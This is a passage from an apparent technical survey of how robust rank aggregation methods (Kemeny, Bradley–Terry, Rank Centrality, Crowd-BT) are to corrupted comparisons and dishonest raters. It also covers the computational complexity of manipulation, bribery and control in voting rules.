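A later robust version of the Plackett–Luce objective, in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026), is meant for training language models on corrupted rankings.

### Breakdown points of consensus rankings

A ranker can also skip the scores and look for the ordering that best represents all the labels. The Kemeny consensus is the ordering with the smallest average Kendall distance to them. Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis*, ask how much of the distribution of labels an attacker must change to move such a consensus by a given amount. With $p$ for the honest distribution, $q$ for the corrupted one and $T$ for the rule that produces the consensus, they define the breakdown function

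$$\varepsilon^*(\delta)=\inf\Big\{\varepsilon>0:\ \sup_{q:\,\mathrm{TV}(p,q)\le\varepsilon} d\big(T(p),T(q)\big)\ge\delta\Big\}.$$

TV is total variation distance, the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. $d$ is the share of item pairs that change order. A single breakdown point would be less informative, because an attacker may need very different budgets to swap two neighbours and to reverse the whole list.

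For the Kemeny consensus, a simple attack gives an upper bound on this function. The attack replaces some of the labels that match the consensus with its exact reverse. In one example with four items, changing less than 5 per cent of the distribution was enough to reverse more than half of the pairs. This figure does not generalise, because the share an attacker must change is large when nearly all raters submit the same order and tiny when raters are spread almost evenly over all the orders.

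Near-ties are the common weak point. In another example from Goibert and colleagues, the consensus is A, B, C, D, but only 51 per cent of raters put C above D. An attacker who alters slightly more than 1 per cent of the labels can swap C and D, no matter how strongly the raters agree about the rest. Goibert and colleagues compare this to fake reviews that lift a product just above its closest competitors.

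Burying helps against the Kemeny rule too. In the earlier example with ten raters, three had the honest ranking A, B, C, D. If all three submit D, A, B, C instead, the raters split 5–5 between D and A, and two orders tie for the consensus, one led by D and one by A. If the three bury A by moving it to last place and submit D, B, C, A, that order becomes the only consensus.

Adding items may make the aggregate ranking easier to corrupt. The thresholds that *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) derives shrink with the number of items $n$, roughly as $1/n$ for the Copeland rule, which counts an item's majority wins, and as $1/n^{3/2}$ for Borda. Both thresholds fall to zero as preferences become uniform.

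Goibert and colleagues propose tying items that the raters barely distinguish. Their Downward Merge procedure starts from the Kemeny consensus and ties neighbouring items if every pair in the tied group is within a chosen threshold of a 50–50 split. A threshold of 0.5 ties all the items, which makes the result impossible to attack but also useless. The procedure merges the least evenly split qualifying group first, because starting with the most evenly split pair would make some valid groupings unreachable. They tested it on distributions over four items, with an attacker who wanted to change at least one pair. When the raters were nearly split between two neighbouring orders, the procedure made the consensus much harder to change and hardly worse as a summary of the labels. Random Plackett–Luce distributions gave similar results. There was no gain when raters were almost unanimous or almost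 evenly spread.

Part of the gain comes from how they measure damage. Their main distance does not count a change from a tie to a strict order, so an attacker who breaks a tie for first place between two products adds nothing to the measured damage, even though one of the products loses first place.

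## How much corruption a ranking method can survive

The breakdown function of Goibert and colleagues applies to a consensus of full rankings. For scores fitted to pairwise comparisons, the corresponding limit is the amount of false data beyond which no method can recover the true scores. Published values for this limit range from 50 per cent to less than 1 per cent, partly because researchers count false data in different units.

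### Corrupted pairs and dishonest raters

*Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) measures corruption by the number of corrupted pairs. In its model, the organiser collects $L$ comparisons for each compared pair and records the share each item won. The attacker knows the true scores and all the data, and may replace that share with any number, delete the pair, or invent results for a pair nobody compared.

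Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine (2022), in *Byzantine Spectral Ranking*, measure corruption by counting dishonest raters. Honest raters vote according to the Bradley–Terry model. Dishonest raters know the true scores, the honest votes and the algorithm, and can coordinate, but they can only cast their own votes.

Suppose ten raters each judge all six pairs in the four-item example, and one of them lies about every pair. Datar and colleagues would call this 10 per cent corruption. Agarwal and colleagues would call it 100 per cent, because every pair now has a false vote, although no vote share has moved by more than ten points. Now suppose someone rewrites all ten A–B votes in the database. That corrupts one pair in six but alters the records of all ten raters.

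The gap between the share of dishonest raters and the share of corrupted pairs widens as each pair receives more votes. If a twentieth of the raters are dishonest and each pair gets 20 votes from randomly chosen raters, about 64 per cent of pairs contain at least one dishonest vote. Datar and colleagues convert the guarantee of Agarwal and colleagues in this way and find that the share of dishonest raters it can tolerate shrinks towards zero as items are added. The conversion is pessimistic because it treats a pair as corrupted even if only one of its 20 votes is false.

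### When the true scores can be recovered

Agarwal and colleagues first consider the case of unlimited comparisons per pair, where every honest vote share equals its true probability. They find that the true scores can be recovered if and only if, for every cut (a division of the items into two groups), more than half of the compared pairs that cross it are uncorrupted.

The condition is necessary because adding the same constant to the scores of any group of items doesn't change the score gaps within the group or among the items outside it. Only pairs that cross the cut between the group and the other items fit the original and shifted scores differently. If the attacker makes half of those pairs fit the shifted scores, the data support both sets of scores equally and no method can determine which is correct.

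The condition is also sufficient. Any two different sets of scores divide the items into groups within which both sets agree on the gaps between items. Each pair that crosses the cut around one of these groups fits at most one of the two sets, so only one set can fit a majority of the pairs crossing that cut.

Agarwal and colleagues give an example with five items of strengths 7, 14, 14, 14 and 21. Seven pairs are compared, and three of them link the first two items to the rest. An attacker who changes the results for those three pairs can make the strengths appear to be 14, 28, 8, 8 and 12. The item that was weakest now ranks second, and the corrupted data fit a Bradley–Terry model perfectly.

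An attacker needs to corrupt little data when few compared pairs cross a cut between two sets of items. By falsifying five of an item's ten pairs, an attacker can place it anywhere, however much honest data there is about the other items. Limiting the corruption per item doesn't prevent this. For example, suppose there are two groups of 50 items, with every pair compared inside each group and each item also compared with one counterpart in the other group. Corrupting 25 of the 50 pairs between the groups makes the gap between them unrecoverable, although those 25 are only 1 per cent of all compared pairs and at most 2 per cent of any item's pairs.

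The complete graph on four items survives one corrupted pair but not two. A chain or a star survives none, because each of its links is a bridge. A cycle has no bridges, but it also survives none, because any two of its links form a cut. A nonzero residual around the cycle shows that at least one link is corrupted but doesn't identify which.

Random graphs tolerate more corruption. If each pair is compared with the same probability, independently of the others, and the graph is dense enough to be well connected, the limit is a quarter of each item's pairs. An attacker can split the items into two halves, so that about half of each item's opponents are in the other half, and then corrupt half of the pairs between them. If less than a quarter of each item's pairs are corrupted, then with high probability, any split of the items into two groups leaves most of the pairs between the groups uncorrupted.

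### Finding the corrupted pairs

Agarwal and colleagues still need a fast way to find the one set of scores that fits. They use the fact that under Bradley–Terry the odds multiply along a path. In the four-item data, A's odds against B and B's odds against C are both 6 to 4, so A's odds against C should be 2.25 to 1, close to the observed 7 to 3. After an attacker changes A–B to 3–7, the same calculation gives A only a 39 per cent chance against C, compared with the observed 70 per cent. At least one pair in that cycle must be off by more than sampling error allows. Their algorithm has four steps.

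1. List the inconsistent cycles, up to a length of $4+\log n/\log d$, where $n$ is the number of items and $d$ is the average number of opponents per item.
2. Give each pair a suspicion value between 0 and 1. Make the total as small as possible, while requiring the values in each inconsistent cycle to add up to at least 1 and capping the total for each item.
3. Delete every pair whose value is at least $\log d/(5\log n)$.
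4. Fit the remaining pairs with a variant of Rank Centrality.

The second step is a linear program, which standard software can solve. Denser graphs help because their cycles are shorter, so the required total of 1 is spread over fewer pairs and the false ones are easier to isolate.

The guarantee holds if the corrupted share of each item's pairs is at most

$$\frac{\log d}{125\log n}.$$

When corruption stays within the method's tolerance, the error in the scores shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\log n/L}$, the same rate as with clean data. But the tolerance never exceeds 0.8 per cent, far below the theoretical limit of 25 per cent. Even on a complete graph, there must be at least 126 items before the tolerance allows one corrupted pair per item. With 1,000 items, each item needs about 170 opponents to be allowed one corrupted pair.

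The pruning algorithm did much better than this in experiments. Agarwal and colleagues simulated 50 items with about eight opponents each and roughly 1,565 comparisons per compared pair, then corrupted 5 to 25 per cent of the pairs of items on one side of a cut. The pruning algorithm's error stayed nearly flat until corruption became heavy, while the errors of maximum likelihood and the Rank Centrality variant without pruning rose steadily. Tests on sushi preferences and Irish election data gave similar results.

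Those two data sets were chosen because they contain full rankings, which cover every pair. Earlier researchers had used data sets of animated GIFs and YouTube videos, but both contained cuts that a single corrupted pair could break. For ordinary comparison data, the shape of the graph may therefore be a bigger obstacle than the choice of algorithm.

### Colluding raters

Dishonest raters can bias every pair's vote share, though they can't replace any share entirely. Datar and colleagues show that Rank Centrality fails when dishonest raters simply always vote for the weaker item. If a fraction $f$ of raters do this, a stronger item that honest raters prefer with probability $p$ wins only a share $(1-f)p$ of the votes. More data doesn't remove the bias. In the four-item example, honest raters prefer the stronger of two neighbouring items with probability about 0.6, so the two change places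 once more than a sixth of the raters are dishonest.

Their remedy is to remove suspicious raters before running Rank Centrality. For each item, the organiser picks $k$ raters at random and asks each of them to compare it with all $d$ of its opponents. For each of the $2^d$ ways to label the opponents +1 or −1, the algorithm adds up each rater's votes with those signs and finds the median total. An honest rater's votes are independent, so their total strays from its expected value by only about $\sqrt d$. If a rater lies about many opponents, their total strays by an amount proportional to $d$ under the labelling that matches the lies. As long as most raters are honest, the median stays close to the expected value for an honest rater. If too many raters' totals are far from the median under some labelling, the algorithm discards those raters' votes on that item.

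Checking every labelling is slow, so a faster version splits the opponents into groups of about $\log_2 n$ and checks each group separately. Its running time grows with the square of the number of items.

Both versions tolerate any fixed share of dishonest raters below one half. For the slower one, Datar and colleagues prove that the relative error is at most

$$480\,b^{5/2}\max\left(\frac{d_{\max}}{k},\ \sqrt{\frac{\log k}{d_{\min}}}\right),$$

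where $b$ is the ratio between the largest and smallest strengths, and $d_{\max}$ and $d_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest numbers of opponents. The square-root term allows for raters who lie just little enough to stay inside the accepted range. More votes on the same pairs don't reduce it, but more opponents per item do.

The guarantee requires a lot of data. With 40 per cent of raters dishonest, each pair needs at least 450 times as many votes as an item has opponents, or 9,000 votes per pair if each item has 20 opponents. Even when all items are equally strong, the bound falls below 100 per cent only once each item has about five million opponents. The result shows that a filter can work on very large data sets, but gives little indication of how accurate it will be on any existing one.

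Without outside information, no method can survive the corruption of half or more of the raters. Suppose that half the raters vote according to one set of scores and half according to another. The data are the same whichever half is honest, so a method that is right in one case is wrong in the other. An organiser can get past this limit by adding some trusted judgments, which help distinguish the two cases. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016) uses this approach to select high-quality items from ratings, and its guarantees hold even when most raters are unreliable and collude.

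Datar and colleagues tested their faster filter on 200 simulated items, with 100 votes on each of about half the possible pairs. They had to relax the cutoffs from the proof, which would remove no raters unless there were more than $10^{21}$ items. When roughly 30 per cent of raters were dishonest and always voted for the weaker item, Kendall's tau between Rank Centrality's ranking and the true order fell to about 0. Filtering made the ranking more accurate under all four dishonest strategies they tried. The filtered ranking was least accurate when all dishonest raters followed the same random order, but filtering still roughly halved the error.

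On 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, the slower filter reduced the error in the scores for most strategies but improved the order only slightly, because several kinds had nearly equal scores. None of the strategies in either test was designed to evade the filter, so the results are little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who knows how it works.

### Estimating each rater's reliability

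Crowdsourcing researchers usually keep all the raters and give them different weights. The best-known model, Crowd-BT, comes from a 2013 paper by Xi Chen and three co-authors. As Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, present it, rater $s$ prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability

$$\eta_s\,\sigma(\theta_i-\theta_j)+(1-\eta_s)\,\sigma(\theta_j-\theta_i),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\eta_s$ is the rater's reliability. A value of 1 describes an honest Bradley–Terry rater, 0.5 someone who answers at random, and 0 someone who reverses every answer. The fit estimates the scores and reliabilities together.

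Crowd-BT handles some attackers very well. A rater who always votes for the weaker item damages Rank Centrality, but Crowd-BT can learn to reverse such votes and use the information in them. Raters who answer at random and raters who always choose the option on the left both lose their influence, though *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) notes that Crowd-BT can't tell these two types apart.

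The formula also gives the same probabilities if every score changes sign and each $\eta_s$ becomes $1-\eta_s$. The votes alone therefore can't show whether a group of raters is lying or everyone else is. Anyone using Crowd-BT needs questions with known answers to start from, or some other reason to believe that most raters are honest.

If a method assigns each rater a single reliability value, colluders can exploit this by answering truthfully on most pairs and lying only on those that matter. In the four-item example, three raters put B first by changing only their A–B votes. Each changes one of six answers, and four of the ten honest raters also gave the changed answer, so the colluders' estimated reliability hardly falls.

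Colluders may even gain influence. Shejole and colleagues use a related model in which the probability that rater $s$ prefers item $i$ to item $j$ is $\sigma(\beta_s(\theta_i-\theta_j))$, with $\beta_s$ running from −1 for an adversary to 1 for an ideal rater. In their fitting equations, a vote changes the scores in proportion to its rater's $\beta_s$. Honest raters sometimes prefer the weaker item, as Bradley–Terry predicts, so a colluder who knows the likely order and always picks the stronger item looks more reliable than an honest rater. The colluder can then use the extra weight on the target pair. Known-answer questions are a weak defence if raters can easily recognise them. The organisers of a large face-age data set removed raters who failed on pairs with big age gaps, but a colluder could answer those correctly and lie about close pairs.

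Shejole and colleagues added artificial bad raters to that data set, which has 9,150 images, 4,091 raters and about 250,000 comparisons. The added raters answered at random, favoured one side of the screen, gave inverted or misleading answers, or were a mix of these types. When bad raters made up as much as 44 per cent of the total, their method and two similar ones remained the most accurate, followed by Crowd-BT. Plain Bradley–Terry and Rank Centrality became much less accurate. Without added bad raters, the methods were about equally accurate, with a tau of 0.580 for the new method and 0.575 for plain Bradley–Terry.

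These are good results against careless raters and crude sabotage, but the tests did not include raters who lie selectively. Each added rater also made about as many comparisons as an original one, around 61 on average. In simulations, all the methods became less accurate as the same number of comparisons was spread over more raters, as would happen in an attack from many single-use accounts.

The theoretical guarantee is also limited. It concerns whether the fitting procedure converges, and the main theorem assumes that all scores lie between −0.1 and 0.1, which means the strongest item would beat the weakest at most 55 per cent of the time.

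### Privacy noise gives fake users more weight

Some organisers deliberately add noise to honest answers through local differential privacy. Each user's device randomises the answer before sending it, so the organiser can't be sure what any individual said. The organiser then corrects the totals for the expected noise. *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy for Ranking Estimation* (Zhan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) shows how fake users can exploit this correction.

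They study rankings by popularity, not pairwise comparisons. Each user has one of $m$ items, and the ranking depends on how many users have each. In the simplest of the three protocols they attack, a device reports the true item with probability $p$ and each other item with probability $q$, where

$$p=\frac{e^{\epsilon}}{e^{\epsilon}+m-1},\qquad q=\frac{1}{e^{\epsilon}+m-1}.$$

Each real user's report is randomised for privacy, naming their true item with probability $p$ and any particular other item with probability $q$. To estimate how many users hold an item, the organiser subtracts the reports expected from noise and divides by $p-q$. Fake users can skip the randomisation, so each of their reports adds about $1/(p-q)$ users to the estimate for the item they choose. With 100 items and $\epsilon=1$, where a smaller $\epsilon$ gives more privacy, that is about 59 users. An attacker therefore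 needs about $(p-q)g$ fake users to close a gap of $g$ real ones.

| Privacy setting, 100 items | Fake users needed to close a gap of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| $\epsilon=1$ | 17 |
| $\epsilon=3$ | 160 |
| $\epsilon=6$ | 801 |
| No added noise | 1,000 |

The attack repeatedly finds the chosen item that can overtake a rival with the fewest fake users, and assigns it that many. In a simulation with 100,000 real users and $\epsilon=1$, 5,000 fake users could lift ten chosen items to the top even when divided equally among them. An attacker who knew only the current order and a rough range of frequencies still got at least 80 per cent of the gain available with full knowledge. Zhan and colleagues also tested recent defences designed for attacks on frequency estimates and found them insufficient.

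The effect would be weaker for pairwise comparisons, because each answer has only two options. With $m=2$ and $\epsilon=1$, the same formula gives a fake vote the weight of about 2.2 honest ones. Even when honest raters all agree, their reports split 73–27, so fake raters can reverse the result once they make up about 32 per cent of the total, instead of 50 per cent.

### Recent guarantees against weaker adversaries

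Several results from 2025 and 2026 have good error rates but restrict what the adversary can do. In *Entrywise Error Bounds for Spectral Ranking with Semi-Random Adversaries*, Lee, Makur and Singh (2026) let an adversary add comparisons on chosen pairs, but the answers must still be honest. The extra comparisons can still do harm because they may create bottlenecks in the random walk that Rank Centrality uses.

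If every pair has at least probability $p$ of being compared, and each compared pair gets $k$ votes, Lee and colleagues show that the largest error in any item's score, relative to the largest score, is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{npk}},$$

provided that no severe bottleneck appears. This is the best possible rate for evenly sampled data. When there are bottlenecks, they reduce the weight of over-represented pairs. That restores the rate if items have at least about $\sqrt n$ opponents each, although the proof also requires more than 10,000 votes per pair. In simulations with 30 to 135 items, reweighting reduced the error on badly unbalanced graphs and made little difference on evenly sampled ones.

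Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*, drop the Bradley–Terry formula and choose the order that agrees with the most rater preferences. If each of $m$ raters compares one random pair, the share of wrongly ordered pairs is at most of order $n\log n/(mq^2)$, where $q$ is the smallest margin by which any rater favours the better item. Raters can differ greatly in skill, but each must be more likely to be right than wrong on every pair, so even one deliberate liar violates the assumption.

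Other methods look for isolated errors. *Exploring Outliers in Crowdsourced Ranking for QoE* (2017) describes a robust regression that detects and removes a small number of bad comparisons before a least-squares fit. *CURATRON* (2024) fills in missing entries and cleans corrupted ones in the table of preference probabilities. In simulations with sparse adversarial corruption, it had lower error than Rank Centrality, maximum likelihood and Borda. The cut condition still limits both methods, because if most of the pairs across a cut are false and agree with one another, the honest pairs look like the outliers.

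### Do these guarantees cover the published attacks?

No method can recover the true ranking from the 2021 attacks that scrambled whole rankings when, as in the ten-item simulations, they make most of the votes false. The 2022 attacks on HodgeRank and Rank Centrality set no limit on how much the attacker can change, so no guarantee covers them in general. In the four-item example, the HodgeRank attack changes all three pairs that involve D, which leaves no honest pair across the cut between D and the other items. An attack that only swaps two leading items could stay within the cut condition by changing a single pair. But the pruning algorithm is certain to remove a pair only if its vote share is far enough from the truth. For 100 items of nearly equal strength on a complete graph, a shift of ten percentage points is far enough only with more than 700,000 comparisons per pair. With a realistic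 amount of data, an attacker could make a smaller change that the algorithm isn't guaranteed to remove.

The sequential attack by Ma and colleagues seems closer to what Datar and colleagues can handle, because false votes were always a minority of the final data. But the guarantee of Datar and colleagues requires the organiser to choose raters at random and decide which pairs they judge, whereas the sequential attacker chooses the pairs. When inserted votes put D first in the four-item example, they are a small share of all the data but make up 11 of the 21 votes between A and D. An organiser who assigned pairs at random and prevented people from opening extra accounts could stop the attacker from concentrating votes in this way, but people could then no longer choose what to vote on.

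## How hard it is to compute a successful manipulation

An attacker who can change enough votes must still work out which ones to change. In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proposed that this calculation could protect elections if it took too long to be worth attempting. In *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control*, Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2008) imagine a committee chair who could rig an election but would need a million years of computing to find out how. This protection exists for some voting rules and some kinds of attack. It is weakest against attacks that flip comparisons, because a standard algorithm quickly finds the smallest such attack in the best-understood case.

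### Manipulation, bribery and control

Researchers classify these attacks by who acts and what they can change. In manipulation, some raters misreport their preferences, usually knowing how everyone else voted. In bribery, an outsider changes other people's votes. *Coalition Tactics* (2026) gives a typical definition, in which every change to a vote has a cost and the briber has a budget. In control, someone, often the organiser, changes which raters or items take part.

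| Attack | What changes | Equivalent in comparison data |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | the manipulators' own votes | inserting false labels or comparisons |
| Bribery | everything a bribed rater submitted | flipping any number of one rater's comparisons |
| Microbribery | single pairwise votes | flipping comparisons one at a time |
| Control through raters | who votes | inserting or deleting a rater's whole record |
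| Control through items | what is on the ballot | inserting or deleting an item with all its comparisons |

The *Handbook of Computational Social Choice* (Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues, 2016) recounts a case of control from AD 105. The Roman Senate had to choose between acquittal, banishment and death for a group of prisoners. Acquittal had the most supporters but no majority. A senator who wanted a harsh sentence withdrew the death penalty from the ballot. Its supporters moved to banishment, which won.

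Each attack can be constructive, meant to make a chosen item win, or destructive, meant to stop an item from winning. The usual question is whether any attack within the budget succeeds.

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check. No known method solves an NP-hard problem in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size) on every input, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

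### Results by voting rule

Under the Borda rule, a label over four items gives 3 points to the first item, then 2, 1 and 0. A single manipulator can find the best label with a greedy algorithm that Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick published in 1989:

1. Put the chosen item first.
2. Go down the remaining places, giving each one to any unplaced item that can take its points without catching the chosen item.
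3. If no item fits a place, no single label works.

The order in which the algorithm places the items doesn't matter, because an item that fits in a high place also fits in every lower one. In the four-item example, B has 17 points and A has 21. One extra label can lift B only to 20, so A fits nowhere and the algorithm fails. Two extra labels with B first and A last put B ahead, 23 to 21.

Coordinating several labels is harder. In *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation* (2011), Davies and three co-authors proved that the problem is NP-hard for just two manipulators, and Nadja Betzler and two co-authors proved the same result that year. Each rival can gain only a certain number of points before it catches the chosen item, and the manipulators have to arrange the two labels so that every rival stays within its limit. A special case of this is a known NP-hard problem, which asks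 for two orderings of the numbers 1 to $n$ that add up, position by position, to a given list of totals. *New Complexity Results on Coalitional Manipulation of Borda* (2020) still listed the case of more than two manipulators as open.

The two-manipulator result also applies to Bradley–Terry when every rater orders all the items and the ranker uses rank breaking. The fitted order is then the Borda order, so choosing two false labels to add to the data is NP-hard. The difficulty appears only with many items. With four items there are 24 possible labels, and two manipulators can try all 300 possible pairs.

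Other rules vary widely in how hard they are to manipulate. *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation* lists single transferable vote, ranked pairs and a version of Copeland's rule as NP-hard for one manipulator, and maximin as NP-hard for two. *Coalitional Manipulation for Schulze's Rule* (2013) showed that Schulze's rule is easy to manipulate with any number of manipulators.

The Kemeny rule is difficult for the organiser too. In *Kemeny Consensus Complexity*, Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2021) proved that even checking whether a given ranking is a Kemeny consensus is coNP-complete, so a fast check would give fast methods for every problem in NP. Yet manipulators who want a particular full ranking don't need to compute anything, because their best vote is that ranking. Manipulation can be much harder with a different goal or setting. For votes on logically connected statements,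 *Complexity Results for Manipulation, Bribery and Control of the Kemeny Procedure* (2016) places it in a class that computer scientists believe is harder than NP.

Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra, in *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?*, found settings in which bribery is NP-complete although manipulation is easy. Copeland's rule gives an item one point for each majority win and $\alpha$ points for each tie, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Faliszewski and colleagues proved that bribery under this rule is NP-hard for every such $\alpha$.

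Their proof turns a covering puzzle into an election. The puzzle gives $3k$ elements and a list of three-element sets, and asks for $k$ sets that together contain every element exactly once. In the election:

- Each element becomes a candidate who leads the briber's favourite, $p$, by one vote.
- Each set becomes a voter who ranks its three elements above $p$ and all the other elements below.
- Three strong candidates lead $p$ by $2k-1$ votes each.

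The briber can pay $k$ voters, and $p$ has to beat all of these candidates to share first place. Overturning a strong candidate's lead of $2k-1$ takes $k$ changed votes, so every bribed voter must have originally preferred all three strong candidates to $p$. Among such voters, only the set voters also rank any elements above $p$, and each can change the result for just three elements. The bribe therefore works only if the $k$ chosen sets cover all $3k$ elements. Anyone who could always solve the bribery problem quickly could also solve the puzzle quickly.

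How hard control is depends on what the attacker can change. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick found in 1992 that under plurality, where the item with the most first places wins, control by adding or deleting voters is computationally easy but control through candidates is hard. Faliszewski and colleagues showed that Copeland's rule with half-point ties resists every standard form of constructive control, in which the attacker tries to make a chosen candidate win. Stopping a candidate from winning by adding or deleting candidates is easy under the same rule. They also gave new proofs of two of the 1992 results on Condorcet elections, because the original proofs relied on voters who were indifferent between candidates, which the model did not allow.

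### Buying single votes

The briber doesn't have to solve the covering puzzle if they can buy pairwise votes separately. One vote against each element candidate and $k$ votes against each strong candidate are enough, a total of $6k$ flips, and they can come from any voters.

Faliszewski and colleagues study microbribery, in which an attacker changes a voter's preference between two candidates without changing the voter's other preferences. They allow preferences to be cyclic, so a voter may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Their model therefore closely matches a database of pairwise comparisons, where an attacker can flip one record without altering the rater's other answers.

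| Copeland variant | Making an item win | Stopping an item from winning |
|---|---|---|
| Odd number of voters, any tie value | easy | easy |
| Even number, ties worth 0 or 1 | easy | easy |
| Even number, ties worth something in between | open in 2008 | easy |

The common version, in which each side gets half a point for a tie, is in the last row. *Nonuniform Bribery* (Faliszewski, 2007) reports a polynomial-time algorithm for it but omits the proof, and the joint paper of 2008 lists the case as open. The other algorithms still work if each flip has its own price.

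In *Swap Bribery* (2009), the briber pays for individual swaps of candidates within a voter's full ranking, and most of the resulting problems are NP-complete. The paper suggests that earlier bribery problems were easy because of their looser model of votes, not because of their flexible prices. If so, an optimal attack on k-way labels should be harder to compute than one on separate comparisons, even though each poisoned label does more damage.

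Research on match-fixing suggests that manipulations of pairwise results can also be computed efficiently. Russell and Walsh (2009), in *Manipulating Tournaments in Cup and Round Robin Competitions*, found that the smallest number of games to throw can be computed in polynomial time for both cup and round-robin competitions.

*Margin of Victory for Weighted Tournament Solutions* (Döring and Peters, 2024) has the result closest to Bradley–Terry. It assumes the same number of comparisons for every pair, ranks items by total wins and counts the votes that an attacker has to reverse. A greedy algorithm can compute this number when the attacker wants to remove a sole leader. For each rival, the attacker first reverses votes that the leader won against that rival, because each reversal closes the gap in total wins by two. If those votes run out, the attacker reverses other votes that the leader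 won or the rival lost, each of which closes the gap by one. In the four-item example, B overtakes A after three reversals, C after five and D after seven, so three are enough to remove A.

Putting a chosen item first takes more care, since the attacker has to keep every rival below it at once. Döring and Peters treat this as a minimum-cost flow problem, which involves moving goods through a network at the lowest total cost. Each vote is one unit of goods and goes to one of the two items it compares. Sending it to the original winner has a cost of 0, and sending it to the other item has a cost of 1. To put D first with $l$ wins, the attacker requires D to receive exactly $l$ votes and every other item to receive at most $l$. Standard software finds the lowest-cost solution in whole votes. The attacker repeats the calculation for every possible $l$.

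| Final wins for D | Flips for a share of first place | Flips for sole first place |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8 | impossible |
| 16 | 7 | 8 |
| 17 | 8 | 8 |
| 18 | 9 | 9 |

The last column uses a limit of $l-1$ for the other items, and its minimum matches the eight flips found earlier.

How quickly a manipulation can be computed depends on the voting rule. Döring and Peters prove that putting a chosen item in the winning set is NP-complete under the Split Cycle and weighted uncovered set rules, although removing a winner is easy under both.

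### What follows for Bradley–Terry

Flipping votes doesn't change the number of votes per pair, so if the data was balanced, Bradley–Terry still ranks the items by their win totals. The flow algorithm therefore finds the smallest set of flips that puts an item first under both Bradley–Terry and HodgeRank. It does not cover Rank Centrality, which can order items differently from their win totals. It also does not cover attackers who insert or delete votes, because the pairs then no longer have equal numbers of votes.

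In most real data sets, some pairs are compared more often than others. For such data, no published theorem appears to settle whether finding the smallest set of flips under Bradley–Terry is easy or NP-hard, but some parts of the problem are easy.

Given how often each pair met, the scores still depend only on the win totals. Each flip moves one win between two compared items, so once the attacker has chosen the new totals, finding the fewest flips is again a minimum-cost flow problem. The unsolved part is choosing the totals. When some pairs met more often than others, an item can finish above a rival that has more wins, so no simple rule determines which totals put D first.

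HodgeRank is simpler here because each flip changes a given score gap by a fixed amount, whatever else the attacker flips. To lift D above one named rival with the fewest flips, the attacker can make the flips that most help D against that rival first. Repeating this calculation for each of the leader's rivals and choosing the smallest set of flips gives the fewest needed to remove the leader. Lifting D above every rival at once is less straightforward, because a flip that helps against one rival may hurt against another.

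Under Bradley–Terry, the effect of a flip also depends on the other flips. On the earlier chain A–B–C–D, where each item beat the next by 12 votes to 8, six flips on C–D put D first, but two flips on each of the three links leave all four items tied. An attacker who ranks the flips once by their initial effect has no reason to prefer putting all six on C–D, because a single flip on any link changes the A–D gap by the same amount.

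With only a few items, an attacker can try every possible table of results. Four items with ten comparisons per pair have $11^6$ tables, or about 1.8 million. For any fixed number of items, the number of tables grows polynomially with the number of votes, so the problem is formally solvable in polynomial time. But ten items already have $11^{45}$ tables, which is too many to try. If flipping under Bradley–Terry is NP-hard, it must be because the number of items can grow.

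### Why an integer program is not a proof of hardness

Ke Ma, Qianqian Xu and their colleagues replaced whole votes with continuous shares in their attacks, partly because integer programming is NP-hard in general. This is a sensible reason to look for a simpler formulation, but it doesn't show that the original attack was hard to compute. Many easy problems can be written as integer programs, including the flow problem that puts D first.

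A hardness proof must start from a problem already known to be hard and show how to turn every instance of it into an attack, as Faliszewski and colleagues did with the covering puzzle. Writing an attack as an integer program goes in the opposite direction, so it shows only that the attack is no harder than integer programming.

The difficulty also depends on the number of candidates. Under Copeland's rule, control by adding or deleting voters is NP-hard in general but takes polynomial time for any fixed number of candidates. Faliszewski and colleagues showed the latter using an algorithm Hendrik Lenstra published in 1983, which solves integer linear programs in polynomial time if the number of variables is fixed. They used one variable for each possible set of pairwise preferences, which gives 64 variables for four candidates. The same algorithm works for HodgeRank flips, because the conditions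 for putting D first are linear in the number of flips on each pair.

### Is worst-case hardness any protection?

A hardness proof concerns only the worst case. If a problem is NP-hard, every method will probably be slow on some inputs, but real elections may not be among them.

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm argued in 2006 that voting rules with certain reasonable properties cannot be hard to manipulate in most cases. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein designed what they called junta distributions to concentrate on difficult elections, and found that manipulation was still easy on average for some rules. Walsh (2010), in *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?*, recommended testing the question by experiment. In many NP-hard problems, difficult cases cluster around a phase transition, where a small change in the input takes the problem from almost always solvable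 to almost never solvable. Walsh's results for voting rules added to doubts that complexity is a barrier at all. Single transferable vote is one of the few rules that are NP-hard for a lone manipulator, but *Detecting Possible Manipulators in Elections* (2014) cites experiments by Walsh in which it was easy to manipulate.

Some manipulators don't need an algorithm. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) proves that under any reasonable voting rule with three alternatives, a random lie by a randomly chosen voter has a non-negligible chance of success.

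Faliszewski and colleagues reply that these results have serious limits. Many depend on a particular distribution of votes or on unproven assumptions. Some also define "easy" so loosely that problems no computer can solve would qualify. A method that is right on most inputs may still take very long on average, which is the distinction in the title of *Frequency of Correctness versus Average-Case Polynomial Time and Generalized Juntas* (2008). Faliszewski and colleagues add that worst-case analysis has to come first, because there is no point in asking how often a problem is hard if it is always easy. *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) proves that bribery remains hard even in two restricted versions, and presents this as support for the view that bribery may be infeasible in practice.

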